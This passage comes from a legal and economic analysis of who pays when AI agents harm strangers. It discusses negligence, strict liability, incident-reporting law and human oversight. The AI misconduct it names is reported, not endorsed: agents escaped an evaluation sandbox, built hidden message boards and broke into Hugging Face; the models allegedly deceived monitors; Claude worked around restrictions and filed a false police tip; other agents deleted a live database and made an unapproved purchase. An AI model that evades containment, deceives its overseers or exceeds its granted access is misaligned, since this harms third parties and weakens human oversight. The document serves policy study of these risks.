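The hacking laws largely solve this problem. Both the federal and the California statutes let the owner of a computer recover the cost of investigating an intrusion, and the federal one also covers the cost of restoring the system. But these laws also require intent or knowledge, which is an obstacle for Hugging Face.

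| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must show about OpenAI | What they could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking statute | Hugging Face; federal prosecutors | It accessed the computers intentionally | Costs of investigation and repair; criminal penalties |
| California computer crime law | Hugging Face; state prosecutors | It accessed the computers, or caused the access, knowingly | Costs of the intrusion and an injunction; criminal penalties |
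| Negligence | Hugging Face | It was careless | Compensation for damaged property, but usually not for purely financial loss |
| Unfair Competition Law | The state; anyone who lost money or property | Its practice was unlawful, unfair or deceptive | An injunction and the return of money; penalties for the state only |
| Public nuisance | Mainly the state | It interfered unreasonably with a public right | An order to end the nuisance |

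A careless developer-operator could thus cause a stranger a large financial loss and owe nothing. The negligence claim would fail because the loss was purely financial, and the hacking claim would fail because nobody at the company knew about the hacking. Members of Congress have proposed bills to make developers liable in such cases. Most strangers have no contract with the developer, but those who do might have a claim under it. If OpenAI had accepted terms of service that forbade unauthorised access to Hugging Face, Hugging Face could sue for breach of contract, which requires neither intent nor property damage.

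### Why the victim might not sue

Hugging Face has the best claim to compensation, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, made requests instead. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI for a public record of everything the models did and for "$100 million worth of computing power" to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. A court would be unlikely to order anything like that. It would base damages on what Hugging Face lost, which may be far less than $100 million, and it has no obvious power to make OpenAI supply computing power for other people's defences.

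Hugging Face also has ordinary business reasons to avoid a lawsuit. It depends on AI companies, including OpenAI, to publish their models on its platform. A trial would let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's own security in front of its customers. It would also be expensive, and after years of litigation a judge might decide that the hacking laws don't apply. Hugging Face hasn't given up its right to sue, however. It has two years from the incident or its discovery to do so under the federal statute, and three under the California one.

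Other victims have even less reason to go to court. An organisation whose records an agent read and left unchanged may have spent a few days checking its systems, and a lawyer would cost more than that work did. If the law relies on victims to enforce it, many of these incidents will never reach a judge. The state's suit can deal with all of them together, but its penalties don't go to the victims.

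### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI is right that it isn't the only company with this problem. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and, according to Fortune, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

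Like OpenAI, Anthropic had built the model and was running it for its own purposes, and the same problem with intent arises. Giving the police false information can be a crime, but only if the person giving it knows it is false. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that the tip existed. The police lost little beyond the time it took to dismiss the message, so suing for compensation would be pointless. If the tip had accused a real person, that person might have sued for defamation, which in many cases requires only carelessness about the truth.

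The two companies acted differently afterwards, which could matter in court. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. Anthropic described its incidents in a public report, called their impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension may help Anthropic show that it acted responsibly once it knew. It could also help a future plaintiff, who might ask why Anthropic hadn't suspended access earlier. American courts generally don't allow later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, but plaintiffs may use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

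The nonprofits' suit of November 12 cites the Philadelphia tip as one of several losses of control. For a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, they have to show that they themselves lost money or property because of the companies' practices, but not that the tip hurt anyone in Philadelphia.

### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act without a victim. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had begun an inquiry in the summer and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

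The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, much like the law Bonta is using. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency doesn't have to prove that a company intended the injury. The law fits a false promise to ChatGPT users about safeguards better than it fits a break-in at a company that wasn't an OpenAI customer. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, so if it wins, the likely result is an order about future conduct, with fines if the company disobeys.

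In the Rytr case, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected that a company shouldn't be held responsible for customers' misuse it had no reason to expect. That objection would not help OpenAI or Anthropic here, because they were running the agents themselves.

### Did anyone have to report these incidents?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, wrote in late July that the Hugging Face incident would not have triggered any of them. Only California's SB 53 was in force at the time. The other two take effect in January 2027.

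SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. The term covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
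- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion falls outside the first three. Bailey's conclusion is less certain for deception. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The July test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's false police tip falls well outside all four.

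Data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data, not the company whose agents broke in, to notify the people affected. California's law also covers only certain kinds of personal data. The state says some of OpenAI's agents reached names combined with birth dates and addresses, but that combination alone does not require a notice.

On the day Anthropic's report came out, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A lower threshold in state law would turn that demand into a legal duty. But it would not have made OpenAI report earlier, because SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI discovered this one only when Hugging Face told it.

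## How does liability change the care a company takes?

Reporting laws take effect after an incident, but the prospect of paying for harm can also change what a company does beforehand. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out economists' standard model of how this works.

A company spends an amount x on care, such as staff and software to monitor its agents. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident causes harm H. The expected cost to the company and its potential victims together is therefore

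x + p(x)H

and the best amount of care is the one that makes this total as small as possible. The company should keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Some accidents will still happen, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do.

A company that never pays for harm bears only its spending on care, x, so in this model it spends nothing. If it pays for all the harm, its own costs equal the total cost of care and harm, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the best one overall. Real companies also worry about their reputation and regulators, so they may take more care than the model predicts. Customers can refuse to buy from a careless company if they can judge how safe its product is. Liability is more important for strangers because they have no business to withhold.

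### When monitoring pays

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer runs an agent for its own purposes, and the agent does 1,000,000 tasks a year. Without monitoring, 100 tasks go wrong, and each failure costs a stranger $50,000. The developer can choose between two levels of monitoring.

| Monitoring | Yearly cost | Failures | Harm to strangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
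| None | $0 | 100 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Standard | $2 million | 25 | $1.25 million | $3.25 million |
| Intensive | $3 million | 15 | $0.75 million | $3.75 million |

Standard monitoring is the best choice. It costs $2 million and prevents $3.75 million of harm, while intensive monitoring would cost another $1 million and prevent only another $500,000 of harm.

Standard monitoring costs $2 million and reduces strangers' losses from $5 million a year to $1.25 million, a difference of $3.75 million. A developer that pays for all the harm will buy it. One that pays for 30% of the harm would save only $1.125 million by doing so, and it won't monitor at all. The developer breaks even if it pays for about 53% of the harm ($2 million divided by $3.75 million).

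A company could easily end up paying less than the full cost of the harm its agent causes. Some victims never find out whose agent harmed them, some have losses that negligence law doesn't cover, and some companies cannot afford to pay. For other victims, suing costs too much. In one of Shavell's examples, a victim who loses $100 would have to spend $200 on a lawsuit. She doesn't sue, so the injurer has no reason to take a $1 precaution that would cut the chance of an accident from 100% to 1%.

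Dividing the blame has a similar effect. The jury in the Benavides case held Tesla responsible for 33% of the victims' losses. A developer that expected to pay that share would save about $1.24 million by monitoring, which is less than monitoring costs, so it would not monitor. If a separate developer and operator each owed half, either would save $1.875 million by monitoring, which is still less than the cost. Neither would pay for it alone, though both would gain if they could agree to split the cost. A developer-operator needs no such agreement and gets the whole saving. This is a good economic reason to expect more care from a company that holds both roles, provided that victims recover most of their losses.

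Liability insurance doesn't necessarily weaken the developer's incentive to monitor. An insurer that can check for monitoring would charge about $1.25 million a year with it and $5 million without it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and only the uninsured part of the loss gives the developer a reason to monitor.

### Negligence and the number of tasks

If courts treat standard monitoring as reasonable care, a developer that skips it could owe $5 million under negligence, while one that spends $2 million on monitoring owes nothing for the 25 failures that still occur. The developer will therefore monitor, as it would under strict liability. The remaining $1.25 million of harm falls on the strangers under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

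The choice between negligence and strict liability affects the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity a company does, as distinct from how carefully it does it. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In the example, the remaining harm is $1.25 a task, which the developer pays for only under strict liability. If monitoring costs $2 a task however many tasks the agent does, each task costs the developer $2 under negligence and $3.25 under strict liability.

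Now suppose that 200,000 of the million tasks are worth only $2.50 each to the developer. Under negligence, the developer runs them and gains $100,000, while strangers lose $250,000. Under strict liability, it would drop them. A court could in theory find the developer careless for running so many tasks, but the court would have to work out how many were worth running, which courts rarely attempt.

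How much this matters depends on how much harm remains after reasonable care. If monitoring left one failure a year instead of 25, the unpaid harm would be only five cents a task, which hardly matters. But in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the possibility that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties, and asks whether negligence would then be adequate.

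Shavell (2018) calls it a serious mistake that American courts reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are uncommon, because this exempts every common one. Under this rule, as companies run more AI agents, the legal case for strict liability would weaken because agents would become more common, even though the total harm would likely rise.

### Care that courts cannot judge

To apply a negligence rule, a court has to know how careful the company was and how careful it should have been. Under strict liability, it only needs to know who caused the harm and how large the harm was. Some kinds of care are very hard for a court to observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

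Many of an AI developer's training choices are similar, such as which behaviour to reward and how many risky situations to include. Suppose a $300,000 change in training would prevent ten of the remaining 25 failures and $500,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the developer makes the change. Under negligence, it already avoids liability by monitoring, so if no court would notice the missing change, the developer would spend $300,000 without reducing its liability.

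In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang are more optimistic about courts. They argue that a developer's safeguards, human oversight and training constraints are concrete evidence of how careful it was. They compare developers with the tugboat owners in a 1932 case, who lost barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time. Mukherjee and Chang think a developer may be in a weaker position than those owners if it has signs of danger and ignores them. They are probably right about a developer whose own tests revealed a problem. But a court can't easily blame a company for failing to discover a safer training method that nobody else has found.

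Product liability only partly solves this problem, despite its reputation for being strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American law on defective designs and warnings has drifted towards negligence. Where a court requires proof of a safer design, a victim would have to identify the $300,000 training change herself. Liability is still strict for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its intended design, and the paper considers the same approach viable for AI.

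The need to prove causation can also distort incentives. Courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. In the example, monitoring would have prevented 75 of the 100 failures, so each of the 100 victims can argue that it would probably have prevented her loss. If monitoring would have prevented only 40, none of them could win on the statistics alone. A developer might then skip the monitoring without having to pay any damages, even if monitoring cost far less than the harm from those 40 failures.

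Courts may also set the wrong standard. If they required intensive monitoring, the developer would comply, because that would cost $3 million, while standard monitoring and the harm from 25 failures would cost it $3.25 million. But the extra $1 million spent on intensive monitoring would prevent only $500,000 of harm. If courts required precautions costing $4 million, the developer would ignore the requirement, buy standard monitoring and pay for the harm. If they accepted a written safety policy as enough, the developer would write one and not monitor.

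Under a negligence rule, a company that can't predict the standard of care will tend to take too much care, according to Shavell, because a little extra spending may save it from paying for all the harm. Developers are in roughly this position now, since nobody has established how much monitoring an agent needs. Strict liability avoids this problem but probably brings more lawsuits. Each lawsuit should be simpler, though, and Shavell finds no clear reason to think that either rule costs less to administer.

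### When the victim can take care too

The example so far assumes that only the developer can prevent failures. That assumption fits when an agent cancels a hotel guest's reservation, but if an agent enters a business's computers, the business could have protected them better. Economists call accidents "unilateral" if only one side can prevent them and "bilateral" if both sides can.

Suppose ten of the 25 remaining failures happen because agents exploit a well-known software flaw. Five hundred businesses have left it open, and each could close it for $200 a year. Closing it everywhere would cost $100,000 a year and prevent $500,000 of harm. But if the developer compensates every victim in full, the businesses have no financial reason to close it.

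The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims recover nothing. Each business then faces a 2% chance of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $1,000, so it will spend the $200. Comparative negligence, which divides the loss when both sides were careless, also leads both to take the right amount of care in Shavell's model.

No ordinary liability rule can give both sides the right activity level, because whoever doesn't bear the losses that remain when everyone takes proper care has no reason to cut back. Shavell therefore prefers strict liability when limiting the injurer's activity matters more, and negligence when limiting the victim's does. For most harm by AI agents, the developer's activity seems more important to limit. Few people would want strangers to stop running websites or booking hotel rooms to reduce the damage agents can do.

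### Paying damages to the state

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) argues that ordinary strict liability would do almost nothing to make automated cars safer.

In his example, two automated cars collide, and their owners, A and B, each lose $25,000. Without liability, each owner bears their own loss. Under strict liability, A pays B $25,000 and B pays A $25,000, so each is still $25,000 worse off. In both cases, neither owner considers the full $50,000 cost of the accident when deciding how safe a car to buy or how far to travel.

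Suppose A can spend $1,000 on a safety feature that prevents an average of 0.025 accidents a year. The feature would prevent $1,250 of harm, so A should buy it. But A doesn't buy it, because it would save A only $625.

Making manufacturers liable leads to the same result. They would recover their costs from customers, ideally through a fee for each mile, since a higher purchase price wouldn't give anyone a reason to travel less. A would pay a fee that covered B's losses, but B's manufacturer would compensate A for A's own losses, so A would again bear only $25,000 per accident.

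Shavell proposes that each owner or manufacturer pay the damages to the state. A then bears his own loss and pays for B's, directly or through the fee, so the accident costs him the full $50,000. This gives him a reason to buy the safety feature and to avoid trips that aren't worth the risk. People who want compensation would insure their own losses. The parties would have a strong incentive to hide accidents, but Shavell expects automated cars to record them electronically.

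Developer-operators mostly don't have the problem that this scheme solves. When an agent harms a stranger, the developer usually loses little itself and receives no compensation. Ordinary strict liability already makes the developer pay the full $50,000 for each failure in the example. Shavell recognises that, generally, if only the victims suffer harm, strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence makes injurers bear all of it.

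Payment to the state could make things worse, because a victim that expects no compensation has less reason to investigate and report an incident, which Hugging Face did. No central system records what every agent does. The scheme makes more sense when agents from two companies harm each other, for example when two trading agents trigger losses for both owners.

### Making the manufacturer pay for the rest

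In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) criticise Shavell's scheme because it leaves victims without compensation and therefore without a reason to sue. They propose "manufacturer residual liability" for robots that a human operates. Under this rule, a careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears her own loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

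Their model has three parties. The operator uses the robot an amount w and spends x on care each time. The potential victim engages in an activity z, such as walking near the robot, and spends y on care each time. The manufacturer spends r on research, and an accident causes a loss L. The total cost is

(wz/r)p(x, y)L + wx + zy + r

Research into better software makes every use of a robot safer, but the manufacturer pays for it only once, however often people use the robot. The manufacturer should therefore keep spending on research until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of harm across all uses. Guerra and her colleagues doubt that negligence law could achieve this, because courts have no good way of knowing how much research would have been worthwhile. If the manufacturer must pay for every accident that wasn't caused by someone else's carelessness, it has a financial reason to work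 out the right amount itself.

Suppose a hotel chain runs the agent from the earlier example and pays $2 million a year to monitor it. The chain has taken reasonable care, so the developer owes the remaining $1.25 million. If the developer recovers this by charging $1.25 a task, the chain's cost rises to $3.25 a task, and the chain drops the tasks that are worth only $2.50. The developer can charge this way only if it can measure use, which it usually can when the model runs on its own servers but not when customers download it. Guerra and colleagues think costs would be harder to pass from operators to manufacturers, because buyers can measure how much they use a robot more easily than they can judge its software.

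The proposal is less convincing for tools that need constant supervision. In the model, the threat of liability makes operators careful, so the manufacturer pays for the accidents that remain. Real drivers still get distracted, and a manufacturer has less reason to design for them if it can avoid liability by showing that the driver was careless. Under this rule alone, if George McGee's carelessness was the main cause of the Benavides crash, he would have had to pay and Tesla would not.

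A developer that runs an agent for its own purposes has no separate operator to blame. Guerra and colleagues leave fully autonomous robots out of their main analysis, but they note that without a human operator their rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless. Shavell's reasoning supports the same rule when only strangers suffer harm. The two proposals therefore lead to much the same result for a developer-operator, although they disagree about collisions between automated cars.

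A hosted agent still has a user who can be careless, for example by giving it access to far more than the task requires. Under residual liability, the user would pay for harm caused by such carelessness, and the host would pay when neither the user nor the victim was at fault. Hosts that already charge by use could easily add the expected cost to their prices. But nobody has tried the rule, and Guerra and colleagues call their predictions theoretical.

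### When aircraft makers could no longer be sued

Evidence from small aircraft suggests that freeing manufacturers from liability can reduce accidents. American manufacturers used to face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most product liability claims over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old.

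Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the change to study how pilots and owners behave when they can no longer sue. Moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the cost, is usually hard to measure because a change in the law affects manufacturers as well as customers. Here the manufacturers had designed and built the planes at least 18 years before the claims ended, so any sudden change in safety probably came from the owners and pilots.

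Helland and Tabarrok analysed a sample of 20,000 aircraft, or 367,176 aircraft-years, from records of more than 210,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. They compared older planes with younger ones before and after the Act. Because accidents are rare, they included extra planes that had been in accidents and adjusted the results for this. The yearly probability of an accident fell by about 11% for planes that lost coverage. A separate comparison of planes that turned 18 after 1994 gave almost the same figure. They found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987, which makes it less likely that the planes' age explains the result. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's summary of the published version, puts the reduction at 13.6%.

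Owners retired old planes sooner, and night flying fell sharply. Pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure, the kind pilots can do most to prevent, declined notably. The evidence that people flew fewer hours overall was weaker. Because the study counted accidents per plane, not per hour flown, part of the improvement came from less flying rather than more careful flying.

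The study supports making users bear losses they can prevent. A pilot decides whether to fly at night and has every reason to decide carefully. Likewise, the user of a hosted agent decides which accounts it can access, and a company like PocketOS can keep the password to its live database out of the agent's reach. But the user can't retrain the model or watch thousands of steps on the developer's servers. Weil and colleagues distinguish harm from an AI system that isn't capable enough, harm from one whose goals conflict with the user's, and harm from deliberate misuse. They expect liability for the first two to fall mostly on developers and providers, unless users knew or should have known about the system's limits.

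The study also doesn't show what would happen if developers stopped paying for harm to strangers, because the Act let people who were not on board continue to sue, however old the plane was. It also freed manufacturers from liability only for planes they had designed long before, whereas a developer-operator can update its agent at any time and monitor it while it works. If liability for current agents ended, the developer could cut its safety spending immediately, an effect the aircraft study was designed to exclude.

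Liability can also lead to more accidents by raising prices. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new planes by 90%. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Developers can replace a hosted model for everyone at once, so old versions are less of a concern. But if liability made hosted agents much more expensive, some users would probably download a model and run it themselves, where no developer would be monitoring it.

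## Would it lead to better human oversight?

Oversight, which the monitoring example treated as a single purchase, would in practice involve paying staff to watch the developer's agents, giving those staff authority to pause them, limiting what the agents can access, and reviewing incidents. A developer that must pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to do all of these, though not always a reason to have people do them.

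Monitoring an agent only helps if a failure develops slowly enough for someone to notice. The intrusion at Hugging Face took days, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and only a limit on the agent's access could have prevented it. Access limits are also easier to defend in court, because a judge can readily establish whether a test environment had a route to the internet, but not how attentively someone watched a screen.

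It is easy to give someone the authority to pause an agent, but using that authority is expensive. Smith and Wansley write that a robotaxi developer that finds a danger in its software can update the software immediately and perhaps introduce a new fault, suspend or restrict its cars and deprive people of transport, or do nothing and risk a crash. Suspension costs the company fares, while strangers bear most of the losses from a crash unless the law makes the company pay. Reviews matter because one incident makes the next one foreseeable, so a company that learned nothing from the first will find the second harder to defend.

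American law doesn't generally require a bystander to rescue a stranger, but a company whose parked lorry starts rolling downhill has to take reasonable care to stop it. A developer-operator is in that company's position because it started the agent and can stop it. A claimant can therefore argue that failing to pause the agent was careless in itself, even if nothing was wrong with the training or design.

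### Remote staff in robotaxi companies

Robotaxi companies show what kind of oversight a developer-operator chooses when it expects to pay for crashes. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run automated vehicles about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to a dispatcher advising a human driver. Other companies said in their replies that they give their staff more power.

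| Company | What remote staff do | Whether they can move the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice when a truck asks for it | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre, or approve one the vehicle proposes | No |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and guide a car that asks for help | No |
| Waymo | Answer a car's questions or suggest a path | Only to get a stopped car off a fast road, at 2 mph; never used outside training |
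| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path or order a short, slow movement | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Waymo's remote agents answer requests for help instead of watching particular cars. An agent from a shared pool replies within seconds, and the car can follow or reject the advice. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars that drive over four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, or about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent is on duty. The number of cars on the road per agent must be lower, since some cars are always parked or charging, but Waymo treats the exact ratio as confidential.

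The companies also monitor their remote staff. Waymo logs every exchange, samples decisions for quality and withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake until they have retrained. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Zoox says it will put fewer robotaxis on the road if its remote staff are too busy, which ties its activity level to the oversight available.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes how seven companies use remote staff to assist autonomous vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and no federal standards govern the work. The companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

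California regulates some of this directly, under new rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that they must reply to a police notice of a traffic violation within 72 hours and report vehicles that get stuck. The California DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather without suspending it. China went further and for years required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, though it has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately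 70 remote assistance agents*.

Liability encourages companies to prevent harm in the cheapest way, which may not be human oversight. For ordinary crashes, where victims can sue, Waymo has spent mainly on software and kept few people on duty, and its injury record suggests that this was a reasonable choice. Liability would also probably not have produced the 30-second rule. If a stalled robotaxi delays a fire engine, the people in the burning house can rarely prove that the delay made the harm worse, so the company seldom pays.

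### The safety driver in Tempe

Uber relied on a person far more heavily when it tested its cars in Arizona. The safety driver in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was supposed to watch the road constantly and brake if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor oversight of its drivers contributed. Uber had earlier stopped putting a second employee in each test car. It could review recordings of its drivers to check that they were paying attention, but rarely did.

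The driver was sentenced to three years' probation, and Uber was not criminally charged. But Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. Blaming the driver would have done little for Uber in a civil case, because employers are generally vicariously liable for their employees' negligence at work. A developer-operator therefore has a financial reason to make sure that the people supervising its system can do their job.

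Uber had that reason before the crash too, and still removed the second employee, so the prospect of paying damages was not enough to produce good oversight. Perhaps Uber underestimated how quickly people become inattentive when a machine usually works. Or perhaps the damages it could expect from a small test fleet seemed minor compared with the gains from launching a robotaxi service early.

### The alert of June 27

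OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, staff traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

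A week later the agents' activity caused an outage in the software service that hosted the board. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

An alert like this can change what counts as reasonable care. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand described carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that pausing an evaluation costs $50,000 and would prevent a break-in that costs strangers $5 million. If the chance of a break-in is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $5,000, so carrying on is reasonable. An alert that raises the chance to one in 20 raises the expected harm to $250,000, which makes carrying on careless. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning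 is why a claimant would concentrate on the decision of June 27, which staff made after a specific warning and with a specific precaution available.

California's attorney general already calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI could answer that the June alert concerned its own network and gave no sign of an attack on another company. The observations in May weaken that answer, because they showed that agents could get out to the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. That may explain the mistake, but it is a poor defence to negligence, since courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company.

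However, hindsight makes any missed warning look obvious. Security staff dismiss many alerts, most of them correctly. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless and how much checking staff did before they let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI's choice of words may also matter. The forum post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI wrote in its blog that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in its technical report. By writing "should", OpenAI comes close to admitting carelessness, not just that an earlier response was possible, and a claimant can generally use a company's own statements against it.

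OpenAI has since changed its default. In June, staff looked for a reason to stop the activity, but staff paged by the most severe alerts are now expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Would companies stop looking for warnings?

A company might prefer not to have alerts if an ignored alert is such good evidence against it. Tesla's records of George McGee's 23 strikeouts helped show that the company knew drivers were misusing Autopilot. A company may also owe punitive damages if it knowingly disregards a danger, but usually not if it never noticed the danger.

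Negligence law limits the advantage of ignorance because a company can be liable for risks it should have known about. Before the incident, OpenAI was already using software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The software covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A claimant could use this to argue that monitoring was feasible and would have prevented the harm. Not having monitored the evaluations would therefore be a weak defence.

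The temptation to avoid creating evidence is stronger when a company has no monitor yet. Suppose a new monitor would raise 1,000 alerts a day, and staff can investigate only 100. The other 900 would go uninvestigated, and any of them might later appear in a lawsuit. The company might instead set the monitor to raise only 100 alerts. A court would want to know whether it chose that setting because the other 900 were trivial, which would be sensible, or to fit its staff, which would be evasive.

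Strict liability largely removes the incentive to avoid learning about risks, because an alert gives the company a chance to prevent harm it would have to pay for and hardly increases what it owes if the harm occurs. Only punitive damages would still make the company owe more because it knew. Under negligence, companies that already monitor have good reason to respond to what they find, but less reason to start monitoring new areas.

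### When there is little custom to follow

To decide what a company should have done, courts often look at what similar companies do. A common precaution is evidently affordable, and its use shows that others saw the danger. Following custom is good evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. The owners of the tugboats without radios were held liable even though they had followed custom. In medical cases, American courts have traditionally given custom more weight, letting the profession's usual practice set the standard.

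An industry custom for remote assistance is beginning to form. In 2023 an industry consortium published a best-practice guide on topics including training and how staff should respond to a vehicle's request. Aurora says its remote assistance conforms to the guide, and Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme against the guide in 2025. But practice still varies. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found average one-way signal delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no agreed limit for safe remote assistance. Because companies keep their staffing ratios and intervention rates secret, an injured person's lawyer can't tell before suing whether a company has fewer remote staff than its competitors.

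Developers of AI agents have even less to follow. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. If every developer contains its tests poorly, a claimant can't show that one of them departed from normal practice and has to persuade the court that the whole industry is careless, which is possible but requires expensive experts. A developer that hires more monitoring staff than its rivals gets little legal credit, because nobody has defined the standard it is exceeding. Shavell's prediction that uncertain standards lead to too much care assumes that companies fear a demanding court. They have less to fear if claimants can't establish any standard.

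OpenAI's 30-minute rule could become the start of an industry standard. If other developers adopt it, a company that lets its agents keep running after a severe alert will have to explain why. But publishing a precise rule is risky, because many courts let a jury treat a company's breach of its own policy as evidence of negligence. Lawyers may well recommend promising to pause "where appropriate" instead, because that promise is much harder to break.

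### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses an agent until a person permits the next step. If a developer runs the agent for its own purposes, one of its employees gives the approval and the developer remains liable. If the developer hosts the agent for a user, the user does the checking for free and may also take the blame.

Approval prompts can nevertheless prevent serious harm. A prompt would have made the agent that agreed to the Davos sponsorship overnight wait until its user woke up. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend, according to *Acting with AI*. The paper proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would make checking back with the user part of the developer's duty of care.

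The same paper discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court blamed the lawyers for failing in their role as gatekeepers. That was fair, because they were trained to check citations and had the time and means to do it. A user whose fortieth prompt of the morning shows a line of code she can't read is in a very different position. If courts treated her click as full consent, developers would have an incentive to add prompts for almost everything, and she would read each one less carefully.

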